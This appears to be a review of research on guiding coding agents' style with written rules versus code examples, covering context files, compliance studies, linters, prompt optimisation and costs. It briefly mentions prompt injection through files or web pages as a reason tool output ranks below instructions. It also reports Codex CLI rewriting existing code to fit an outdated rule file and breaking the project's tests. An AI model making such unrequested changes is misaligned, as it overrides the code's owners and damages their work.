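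Changing the order of the prompt is a weaker fix. Laddha and colleagues found that the first of two conflicting lines in a message usually wins, which would favour putting the instruction before the examples. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, varied the position of the same examples in prompts for ten open models and got the most accurate and stable results with the examples at the start. Moving them to the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of the answers to factual questions without improving accuracy. Neither study tested examples that contradicted an instruction, so neither shows which should come first in that case.

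If the contrary examples are the model's own earlier replies, the user can repeat the rule in the newest message, or start a new conversation to remove those replies. Laddha and colleagues found that moving an operator's instruction from before a competing line to after it raised the rate at which models followed it by 20 to 48 points in Qwen 3 models and by 12 to 20 points in gpt-oss. Even then, the Qwen 3 models followed the instruction in most conflicts in only 3 of 10 set-ups. Canaverde and colleagues found that accuracy in long conversations returned to its starting level whenever the user replaced the old requirement with a new one, but often fell faster afterwards.

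A developer can't count on the model to point out the contradiction. When two instructions conflicted, Laddha and colleagues detected a mention of the conflict or hedging about it in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the instructions. The developer can use the prompt to ask the model to report contradictions before it writes.

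## Do written style rules hold in long coding sessions and real projects?

A coding agent gets style guidance from the rules in its context file, the existing code it reads and the code it has already written in the session. Only the rules are instructions, and both kinds of code act as examples, whether or not anyone intended them to. If the context file requires docstrings but the project has 50 files without any, the agent receives one instruction and dozens of contrary examples.

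Written instructions and the examples in existing code also reach the model in different ways. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) describes how two common agents handle them. Anthropic's Claude Code puts the text of CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, with a notice that these instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". OpenAI's Codex CLI puts AGENTS.md in a similar message without that notice. Existing code enters the conversation only when the agent opens a file, and it arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that a command hidden in a file or web page cannot take control of the agent.

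### How many rules do agents follow in real projects?

The broadest evidence comes from *Do They Do as They Are Told*, which covers 621 versions of context files and 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that Copilot, Claude Code and Codex made in 268 public projects. A language model extracted 14,902 candidate instructions from the context files. The researchers kept the 6,552 that it classed as stating a concrete action with a visible result in the changed files. This excluded instructions like "Run the linter", which have no visible result in those files.

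For each remaining rule, another model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair obeying the rule and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it handled at least two pairs correctly and a second script agreed with it on most of them. This produced 4,123 scripts, and 2,053 of those had at least one real commit to check.

Agents followed the average rule in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed most rules either always or never. They followed 54.4% of the rules in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some. The median rule had just three relevant commits, so small samples account for some of this split. But if agents had followed each rule at random 60% of the time, only 28% of the rules with three commits would have been followed always or never. For rules with at least five commits, that share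 would have been at most 9%, but it was actually 86%.

Errors in the scripts could explain part of the split. In a manual check of 94 accepted scripts, 27 did not test what the rule required, most often because they treated an illustration in the context file, such as a sample filename, as a literal requirement. Such a script would fail almost every commit, and its rule would be counted among those that agents "never" follow. The scripts also read whole files rather than only the changed lines, so one old violation could count against the agent each time it edited the file. But 62.3% of the scripts returned a pass when there was nothing relevant to check. These errors bias the results in opposite directions and their net effect is unknown, so 37.3% is a poor estimate of how many rules agents ignore.

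The study's closest category to naming, formatting and error handling, which it doesn't report separately, is implementation details. Compliance with those rules averaged 63.6%, compared with 49.2% for rules about testing. That difference remained when the researchers looked only at rules with more commits. Copilot followed 66.0% of its rules on average, Claude Code 52.2% and Codex 51.2%, but their context files contained different mixes of rules.

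### Rules that oppose a model's habits

Some of this compliance may be coincidence, because an agent that always writes lower-case names with underscores will obey a rule that requires them. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate coincidence from rule-following by running tasks with the rule removed. They then tested 12 models on 60 multi-turn coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules spread over the system prompt, project files, user messages, and tool and skill descriptions.

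Overall accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, with Claude Opus 4.7 at the top. Every model did worse on rules that opposed the usual default, by 5.8 points on average. That comparison understates the difference, because such rules made up 52% of all verdicts and lowered the overall average too. Comparing them with the other rules alone gives

gap = 5.8 / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 12 points

A language model was involved in 87% of the verdicts, and in a sample of 116 it agreed with a second judge only 62% of the time. The exact scores are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the change is clear. Among verdicts that came entirely from fixed checks, the drop from the overall average was 13 points instead of 5.8.

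Code-style rules accounted for 15.7% of all failures. Their pass rate was somewhere between the 70.9% for rules about what the agent outputs and the 82.6% for numerical limits.

### Does the structure of the file matter?

Common advice is to keep a context file short and put important rules where the model will notice them. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested this advice in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the models wrote this comment in none of 1,669 functions, so habit cannot explain any of the compliance.

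McMillan varied four features of the file. The table shows how often Sonnet's functions contained the comment.

| Feature | Settings | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
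| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of the four had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is fairly strong for length and the contradicting rule, but position and number of files could each still make a difference of up to about six points. The contradicting rule prohibited comments inside functions but did not mention `// @tracked`, and a more direct contradiction might have done more harm.

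These results seem to conflict with *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of common faults in context files. The study examined the files of 100 popular open-source projects and counted 42 as too long, but it took its 200-line limit from Anthropic's advice and did not test how the files affected agents. McMillan lengthened the file with background material and measured only one simple rule, whereas a long file in a real project usually contains many. The number of rules may matter, as it did for Elder and colleagues, even if the number of lines does not.

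### How compliance changes during a session

In McMillan's sessions, compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average, where the odds are the chance of including the comment divided by the chance of omitting it. An agent that began at 70% would be at about 57% ten functions later:

(0.70 / 0.30) × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.31, and 1.31 / 2.31 ≈ 57%

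The average combines tasks with very different results. Compliance did not decline steadily when the agent built a login system, but the odds of compliance fell by 17% per function when it built an analytics page. In that page's component files, compliance went from 98% in the session's first three functions to 14% from the sixteenth onward, while it stayed high in page and layout files. Compliance therefore depended on the kind of code as well as the amount. McMillan noticed the decline only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

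The agent's own omissions may contribute to the decline by serving as examples of breaking the rule. In about two thirds of the sessions, the agent omitted the comment at least once, typically first at the fourth function. After the first omission, it included the comment 55% of the time. But the rule may have had little influence from the start in sessions with an early omission, so these figures do not establish that the omissions caused the decline.

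Existing code could have a similar effect. Compliance was lowest (45%) in the only task that mainly changed existing code, a sidebar whose functions all lacked the comment. It was 71% for the analytics page, which involved a similar number of functions. The two tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

#### Across several turns

Each of McMillan's sessions contained a single request. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, offers a controlled comparison for rules that have to last across turns. Models received formatting rules either in the same message as the request or in the system message. In a second version, an earlier request and a prewritten reply came before the final request, and nothing in the conversation contradicted the rules. The table averages the scores of six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

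| | Everything in one user message | Rules in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Single request | 84.6% | 80.5% |
| With an earlier exchange | 85.9% | 80.3% |

Moving the rules to the system message lowered scores by about 4 points, and adding the earlier exchange increased the loss to between 5 and 6. The loss varied by model. With the earlier exchange, Llama 3.1 lost 12 points, while GPT-4o and Mistral Large lost none. One extra exchange evidently does little damage on average, but these results don't show what happens after fifty.

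Tests of newer models are less direct. Canaverde and colleagues' 50-turn conversations were not coding sessions. Huang and colleagues tested coding over several turns, but their overall scores combine early and late turns.

*ContextEcho* (2026) tests models in more realistic conditions, branching off at several points from 57 long sessions that developers had with Claude Code and Codex CLI. Even leading models drifted, though from their default style rather than from a written rule. For some of them, greater drift went together with much longer outputs. No study seems to have followed one written code-style rule through a long session with a current model. Bohr's experiment includes only one revision, so it is too short to fill this gap.

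### Do agents copy the code around them?

Agents readily copy existing conventions, at least when asked to fit in. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web application for managing tasks and projects, and had agents add a function that retrieves a single task. They studied six choices where either option passed the tests, such as naming a field `project_id` or `projectId`. Two of the agents used Claude models and two used GPT models.

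When the application had no similar functions, the agents chose the same style in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing functions used the opposite style, the agents switched to it in 359 of 360 runs. The request included an instruction to follow the existing code's conventions, but no description of them. The result therefore shows how well agents infer a convention from code, but not necessarily how often they would copy it without that instruction.

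The agents inferred the style almost entirely from the most closely related code. The application had three files for tasks and three for projects. The agents adopted the less usual style in 96% of runs when only the task files used it, and in 4% when only the project files did. For three of the unusual styles, the next table shows how many of 60 runs adopted the style, depending on how many task files used it.

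| Task files with the unusual style | `projectId` | `is_completed` for `completed` | Errors passed to a central handler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 7 | 0 | 27 |
| Two | 36 | 1 | 42 |
| Three | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Agents copied the error-handling style from a single file almost half the time, but they kept using the name `completed` until every task file used the other name. In a mixed codebase, agents can therefore follow one convention for errors and another for names.

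Where an example appears could matter more than how many there are. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used `projectId` in 11 of 15 runs when one example was in the file that lists tasks, but in none when two examples were in the files that create and update tasks. Perhaps the example in the list file worked better because that file, like the new function, only reads data. If so, a developer who wants an agent to imitate a sample should choose one that does a similar job to the new code.

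The researchers also edited the error handling in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions they could classify followed the closest related code.

### When a written rule contradicts the code

Models usually follow a clear rule even when the surrounding code conflicts with it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues made all six existing functions conflict with the style they wanted, then added different kinds of guidance to the request. They tested two of the six style choices on two models, with 60 runs per condition.

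| Guidance | Runs with working code in the requested style |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| Both | 60 of 60 |

This is one of the few direct comparisons of an instruction and an example for coding style, but its design favours the instruction. The written rule stated that it took precedence over the existing code, whereas nothing explained why the example should. All 22 failures with the example came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the other model, gpt-6-sol, followed the example in all 30 of its runs.

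In a separate test, the rule succeeded 60 times out of 60 whether it was in the request or in the context file. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the context file raised successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Coding agents seem able to follow a written rule over conflicting code without being told that the rule takes priority. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the context file prescribed one convention and the code consistently used another, such as `print` instead of a logging library. Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 5.5, followed the file in 86.4% of its choices. Codex CLI, with GPT-6 Sol, did so in 93.9%, even without the priority notice that Claude Code adds.

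#### Outdated rules

Following the file this closely causes problems when it is out of date. Among the 100 context files that dos Santos and colleagues examined, 24 had not changed since they were created, although work on all of those projects had continued. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Claude Code pointed out the conflict between the file and the code in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

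Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, found that agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it in all 39 trials, even where the standard led to worse code. They conclude that an outdated file can be more harmful than no file. But when Xu and Wu gave Claude Code outdated files, it followed them less than half the time on how to store money and configuration settings.

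As a remedy, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own settings file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report the inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex CLI stopped rewriting existing files. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), which analyses rules that developers wrote for their agents, quotes a similar rule that places local style above general style guides.

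The sentence is useful only if the code is a better guide to the team's preferred style than the file is. A team that has just adopted a new convention wants the model to follow the file, because the existing code still uses the old style. Xu and Wu did not test that case, but their sentence would probably lead the model to continue the old style.

#### Why code is easier to overrule than earlier replies

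In Camassa and Shiller's conversations, enough contrary replies overrode the instruction in every model, but in Xu and Wu's study one rule outweighed a whole project's code. Xu and Wu attribute this to the low priority of tool output. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it, because they changed only the instructions and not how the code reached the model. The projects were also small and each session had a single request, so contrary examples had less opportunity to accumulate. A direct test would be to paste the same code into the user's message and see whether its influence grew.

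### Formatters and linters

A team can enforce some style rules with programs instead of relying on the model. A formatter rewrites the layout of code according to fixed settings, and a linter reports code that breaks a rule. Both treat the same code the same way every time. By comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed McMillan's one-line rule in only 60% to 68% of functions under the settings in the table.

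Dos Santos and colleagues confirmed that 58 of their 100 context files nevertheless contained rules that such programs could enforce. The file for Google's adk-python project, for example, specified two-space indentation, a maximum of 80 characters per line and a format for each kind of name. The maintainers later moved that section to a separate file that the agent loads only when needed. The researchers consider such rules a waste of space, since other tools normally check them. But they judged this from the context file alone, which does not show whether a project runs a linter. If it doesn't, the written rule may be the only guidance the agent has.

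A formatter should also help indirectly. Agents copy the code closest to their task, and formatting the existing code would give them consistent examples. None of these studies measured that benefit.

Rules specific to one project may need their own checks. *ContextCov* (2026) presents a system that generates such checks from a context file. In one example, a rule from the editor VS Code is that a function with a single parameter should begin `event =>`, not `(event) =>`. Both forms work, and an agent may well write the second because it is common in other projects. The generated check reports the file, the line and the correction, so the agent can fix the code before saving the change. This works only if the check is right. More than a quarter of the scripts that researchers inspected for *Do They Do as They Are Told* were wrong, so someone should review a generated check before it can block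 work.

Mechanical checks can't enforce rules that require judgement. A linter can check that names are in lower case with underscores, that every public function has a docstring, and that no error handler catches everything. But it takes judgement to tell whether a name is informative, whether a function's purpose is obvious without a docstring, and which inputs are worth checking. Those preferences still have to reach the agent through an instruction or an example, and a person has to review the result.

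## When is it worth using both, and what does each cost?

Bohr got the shortest programs from a prompt with both an instruction and examples, and Davidson and colleagues usually got higher accuracy by adding both kinds of function vector to a model than by adding one. But in other tests, adding examples made little difference or made the results worse. Each addition to a prompt also uses tokens and needs upkeep. For most style goals, it makes sense to start with an instruction and add examples only if a test shows that they help.

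### Adding samples to feedback: the Singleton study

A Singleton is a class that can have only one instance. For example, a car's software might use one to represent the engine. The class has a private constructor, a stored instance and a public method that returns that instance. In *Strategies for Guiding LLMs to Use Software Design Patterns*, Kjellberg, Fotrousi and Staron (2026) asked 13 models to use this pattern in 164 short Java tasks. None of the tasks needed it, so the study measures how well models follow a request about structure, not whether they choose a good design.

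The researchers compared four kinds of guidance. The first was an instruction to make the main class follow the Singleton pattern. The second added feedback that a program was not a correct Singleton, and the third also listed the missing features. The fourth added two correct sample classes. The table averages the published scores over the 13 models. Compliance is the share of required features that the programs contained, and the last column gives the change from a prompt that did not mention the pattern.

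| Guidance | Compliance | Change in share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 81% | +7.5 points |
| Feedback: correct or not | 87% | +10.6 |
| Feedback: missing features | 90% | +10.5 |
| Missing features and two samples | 87% | +2.3 |

Adding the samples lowered the share of tasks passed in 10 of the 13 models. GPT-4o mini had the largest drop, from 68% to 26%. Compliance rose in two models, fell in five and stayed at 100% in the other six. DeepSeek R1 was the clear exception and did best on both measures with the samples. Kjellberg and colleagues do not explain the losses, but some models may have copied content from the sample classes or followed the task less closely in a longer prompt.

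The study didn't test samples alone, or an instruction with samples but no feedback, so it can't show which method works better. It also makes the instruction look more effective than it is, because a model had up to ten tries, with a reminder each time, and the researchers kept its first correct Singleton. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that samples can only help.

Better design does not explain the gains in correctness. GPT-4o mini passed only 4% of the tasks without the instruction and 60% with it. Since it could solve 60% of the tasks while meeting an extra requirement, it must have failed the plain version for some reason other than poor design. Perhaps it returned code in a form that would not compile with the tests, and mentioning a "primary class" fixed that.

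### Tuning examples and tuning instructions

In automatic prompt optimisation, a program tries many versions of a prompt on tasks with known answers and keeps the one that scores best. It can change the instruction, the examples or both. The studies below show which part of a prompt helps a model get answers right on tasks such as reasoning and mathematics. They did not optimise for style.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches on difficult reasoning tasks. The researchers tuned instructions with ProTeGi, which collects the model's mistakes, uses a stronger model to criticise the instruction, and rewrites it. To tune examples, they ran the model on practice tasks, kept its correct answers, and tried 32 random sets of three as examples. The table shows average accuracy on tasks not used for tuning.

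| Prompt | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting instruction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 75.1% |
| Tuned instruction | 68.1% | 65.9% | 80.4% |
| Tuned examples | 71.2% | 75.8% | 83.3% |
| Both | 75.9% | 78.3% | 84.5% |

Tuned examples beat tuned instructions on all three models. Much of the gain came from having any correct examples, since three chosen at random brought Gemini 1.0 Pro to 71.1%. In these figures, the combination gained less than the sum of its parts, although Wan and colleagues describe it as greater. On PaLM 2, the separate gains of 7.8 and 10.9 points add up to 18.7, while using both gained 15.6. On Gemini 1.0 Pro, the combined gain fell only slightly short of the sum.

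The combined prompts had also used about twice as many test runs. But when the researchers held the total at 32, splitting the runs between instructions and examples still did better than using them all on one or the other.

Examples helped partly by showing the model how to lay out its reasoning. One puzzle asks who is dancing with whom after seven dancers have swapped partners several times. The best examples updated the pairs after every swap, and PaLM 2's accuracy rose from 38% to 86%. In another task, the instruction told the model to work in stages but the best examples answered immediately, and the model tended to follow the examples.

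The two categories also overlapped. One of the best "instructions" ProTeGi generated contained several copied examples. It scored 84.5% as a whole, 80.5% with only those examples, and 71.0% without them.

#### GEPA and later results

A newer method reversed the ranking. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, presented an optimiser that tunes only the instructions. It works as follows:

1. Run the current prompt on a few tasks and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors.
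2. Have a language model read this material, work out what went wrong and rewrite the prompt.
3. Test the new prompt on the same tasks. If it does better, test it on a larger set and add it to a pool.
4. Choose the next prompt to rewrite from those in the pool that do best on at least one task, so that a prompt with an unusual strength stays in use.

*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes MIPROv2 as a method that collects examples from successful runs, has a model propose instructions, and searches for the best combination. Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GEPA on six tasks using GPT-4.1 mini. The average score was 53.0 with the starting prompt, 58.7 with MIPROv2 and 65.2 with GEPA.

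GEPA's search also uses detailed feedback, so its lead does not show that instructions are better than examples. A closer comparison is between MIPROv2 with examples and a version of it that tuned only instructions. The instruction-only version averaged 57.1, and adding examples raised the average by 1.5 points. That gain came entirely from one task, answering questions from several documents, where the score rose from 38 to 58. On the other five tasks, the version with examples averaged 2.2 points lower, including a drop from 52.0 to 49.2 on IFBench, the test of instruction following.

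Agrawal and colleagues attribute the shift since 2024 partly to models that follow instructions better. That is plausible, although GEPA's printed prompt contains a couple of short illustrative cases as well as instructions.

Later studies do not settle the question. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) compared GEPA with SIMBA, which added a single easy example to the prompt of a small coding model. GEPA's version solved 8 percentage points more of the 186 tasks, a borderline result (p = 0.059). It could also look up documentation, which SIMBA's version evidently did not do. GEPA solved 35 tasks that SIMBA missed and missed 20 that SIMBA solved. Some of that difference will be chance, but a combination could still do better than either. In the *PrefPO* (2026) experiments, three examples were enough in the cases where examples helped.

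*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports the later result most relevant to style. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test from 85.2% to 90.8%, partly by adding rules about the form of the answer, such as giving exact values instead of decimals. The scoring program rejected answers in the wrong form, so correcting the form raised the score. A team could use the same approach for code by including docstrings or length in the score, but the code could become harder to read if the score didn't also measure readability.

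### What a longer prompt costs

Providers usually charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads. If an output token costs r times as much as an input token, a longer prompt pays for itself within one request when

extra prompt tokens < r × output tokens saved

In Bohr's experiment, adding the two sample functions to the instruction saved another 354 output tokens. With an assumed r of 5, the samples would save money if they took up fewer than 1,770 tokens. Two functions of a few lines each take up perhaps 150, so their cost hardly matters for a single request.

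A coding agent may call the model dozens of times in a session and send the same rules and samples each time. If a context file contains 1,000 tokens of samples and the agent makes 50 calls, the samples add 50,000 input tokens. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, the agent has to write 10,000 fewer output tokens to offset that cost.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request starts in the same way. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* puts the price of storing tokens at 1.25 times the normal input rate. Another of the company's guides, OpenAI's *Prompting*, advertises savings of up to 75%. If each later reading costs a quarter of the normal price, the 1,000 tokens cost as much over the session as

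1,250 + 49 × 250 = 13,500 normal input tokens

and the break-even point falls to 2,700 output tokens. It would be lower still in practice, because code written early in a session usually comes back as input in later calls, so shorter code saves tokens there too.

Prompt caching discounts only the opening text that a prompt shares with an earlier one, so fixed instructions and examples should come before anything that changes. Choosing new examples for each task may improve the output because they are more relevant, but the discount stops where the first new example starts.

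Prompts made of instructions can also be much shorter than prompts with examples. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which contained several worked examples. The difference is often smaller for coding style, since a sample can be a five-line function and a full style guide can run to several pages.

#### Labour and upkeep

None of these studies measured how long people take to write rules or collect samples. A rule such as "leave out docstrings" takes seconds to write. A preference that is hard to describe may take several attempts to put into words, but the project may already contain a good sample of it. The developer still has to check the sample for accidental features and for places where it breaks the rules.

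Automatic optimisation moves some of this work to the computer, but it needs tasks that can be scored reliably. GEPA, one such optimiser, used between about 1,800 and 7,100 test runs per task for the model Qwen3 8B. That may be reasonable for a prompt that a company will use millions of times, but not for one developer who wants fewer comments in their code.

Instructions and examples can both go out of date when the project or the model changes. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 tends to be more concise than GPT-5.5, so an old instruction to be brief can make its answers too short. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude Fable 5.1 uses less formatting than earlier models, so a long instruction against bullet points can lead it to leave out structure that the text needs.

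Tests of prompt tuning also suggest that a prompt needs retesting on a new model. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) ranked five models from 2024 twice, first with a shared prompt and then with a prompt tuned for each model. When they tuned the instructions, agreement between the two rankings averaged only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With five models, swapping two in a ranking changes this number considerably. Tuning also sometimes lowered a model's score. But prompts can transfer well. Prompts that GEPA tuned for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points.

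### What the official guides advise

The three largest developers give different advice about examples, and Google's guides contradict each other. The developers' guides rarely include data, so they are best read as informed advice about each company's own models.

- Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure. It recommends a few that are close to the real use and varied enough not to suggest an unintended pattern. An older version of Anthropic's guide recommended three to five and added that more examples meant better performance, a claim missing from the same advice in the current guide.
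- Google's *Prompt design strategies*, the guide for developers using the Gemini API, recommends always including examples and suggests that clear ones can replace the instructions.
- Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* recommends always accompanying examples with clear instructions, because the model may otherwise pick up the wrong pattern. Both Google guides warn that too many examples can make the output follow them too closely.
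- OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 favours shorter prompts. It advises keeping examples and style guidance when they express a product requirement or correct a problem that someone has measured.
- OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* controls writing style entirely through written instructions, such as a request for clear paragraphs and plain words, and gives no advice on adding sample outputs.

Google recommends examples more strongly than its own illustrations justify. In one, a model turns a restaurant order into a list of fields and includes items the customer did not order, with a quantity of zero. Adding one example that omits such items, together with the opening of the reply, fixes the problem. In the Google Cloud guide, an example shows that field names should be in lower case. In each case, a one-sentence instruction could probably have achieved the same result. The tests on ambiguous examples support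 Google Cloud's position over the other Google position.

In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests with coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15% and cut total tokens by 41% to 66%. OpenAI describes these ranges as directional. The leaner prompts had repeated instructions and examples removed and tool descriptions simplified, so the effect of removing examples can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

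The guides also differ on reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* states that its GPT models, unlike its reasoning models, benefit from more explicit instructions. *Appendix 01* (2026), a third party's summary of OpenAI's advice, recommends trying reasoning models without examples first. Anthropic recommends examples for all its current models, including those that always have reasoning switched on. Google keeps its general recommendation to use examples on the same page as its advice for Gemini 3, which it describes as designed for advanced reasoning. These positions may be compatible if OpenAI mainly means examples that teach a task and Anthropic mainly means examples that show a format. A developer who cares about style has to test the model they are using.

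### Testing one style goal

Suppose a team wants Python functions without docstrings, comments or exception handling that nobody asked for. A first prompt might be:

```
Leave out docstrings and comments. Catch exceptions only if
the task asks for it.

Copy the style of this code, not its content:

import csv

def monthly_totals(path):
    totals = {}
    with open(path, newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
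            month = row["date"][:7]
            totals[month] = totals.get(month, 0) + float(row["amount"])
    return totals
```

The team can then find out what each part contributes:

1. State the rule in a form that a program can check. Here, a short script can count docstrings, comments and exception handlers.
2. Add a sample that obeys every rule. The function above is long enough for its missing docstring to tell the model something. It also opens a file without catching errors, and it includes its import.
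3. Set aside about 20 tasks that played no part in writing the prompt and do not resemble the sample. Their tests should cover empty files and other difficult inputs, or they will miss harm from removing checks.
4. Have the model write each task five times, and record style, length and the share of programs that pass.
5. Remove the sample and repeat the test. Then put the sample back, remove the rule and repeat it again. A last run with neither shows what the model does by default.

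OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 also recommends removing one group of instructions or examples at a time from a prompt that already works. A part's effect within the full prompt can differ from its effect alone. Bohr's two functions, for example, saved fewer tokens alongside the instruction than by themselves. The saving alongside the instruction is the relevant one for someone who already has an instruction in the prompt.

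With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

| Prompt | Functions with a docstring | Programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98% | 91% |
| Sample only | 80% | 90% |
| Rule only | 5% | 91% |
| Rule and sample | 4% | 84% |

Nearly all the compliance on docstrings comes from the rule, and the sample may be reducing correctness. But the 7-point difference in correctness could be chance, because with 100 programs per prompt its standard error is about 4.7 points, even if all the programs are independent. The team could run more tasks to find out, or just drop the sample. If the sample were there for another reason, such as to show how the team divides up a program, the test would need to measure that too.

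If a prompt will guide an agent through long sessions, the team should also ask for a revision or a new feature after the first program, with the rule and the sample still in the prompt, and measure the result again.
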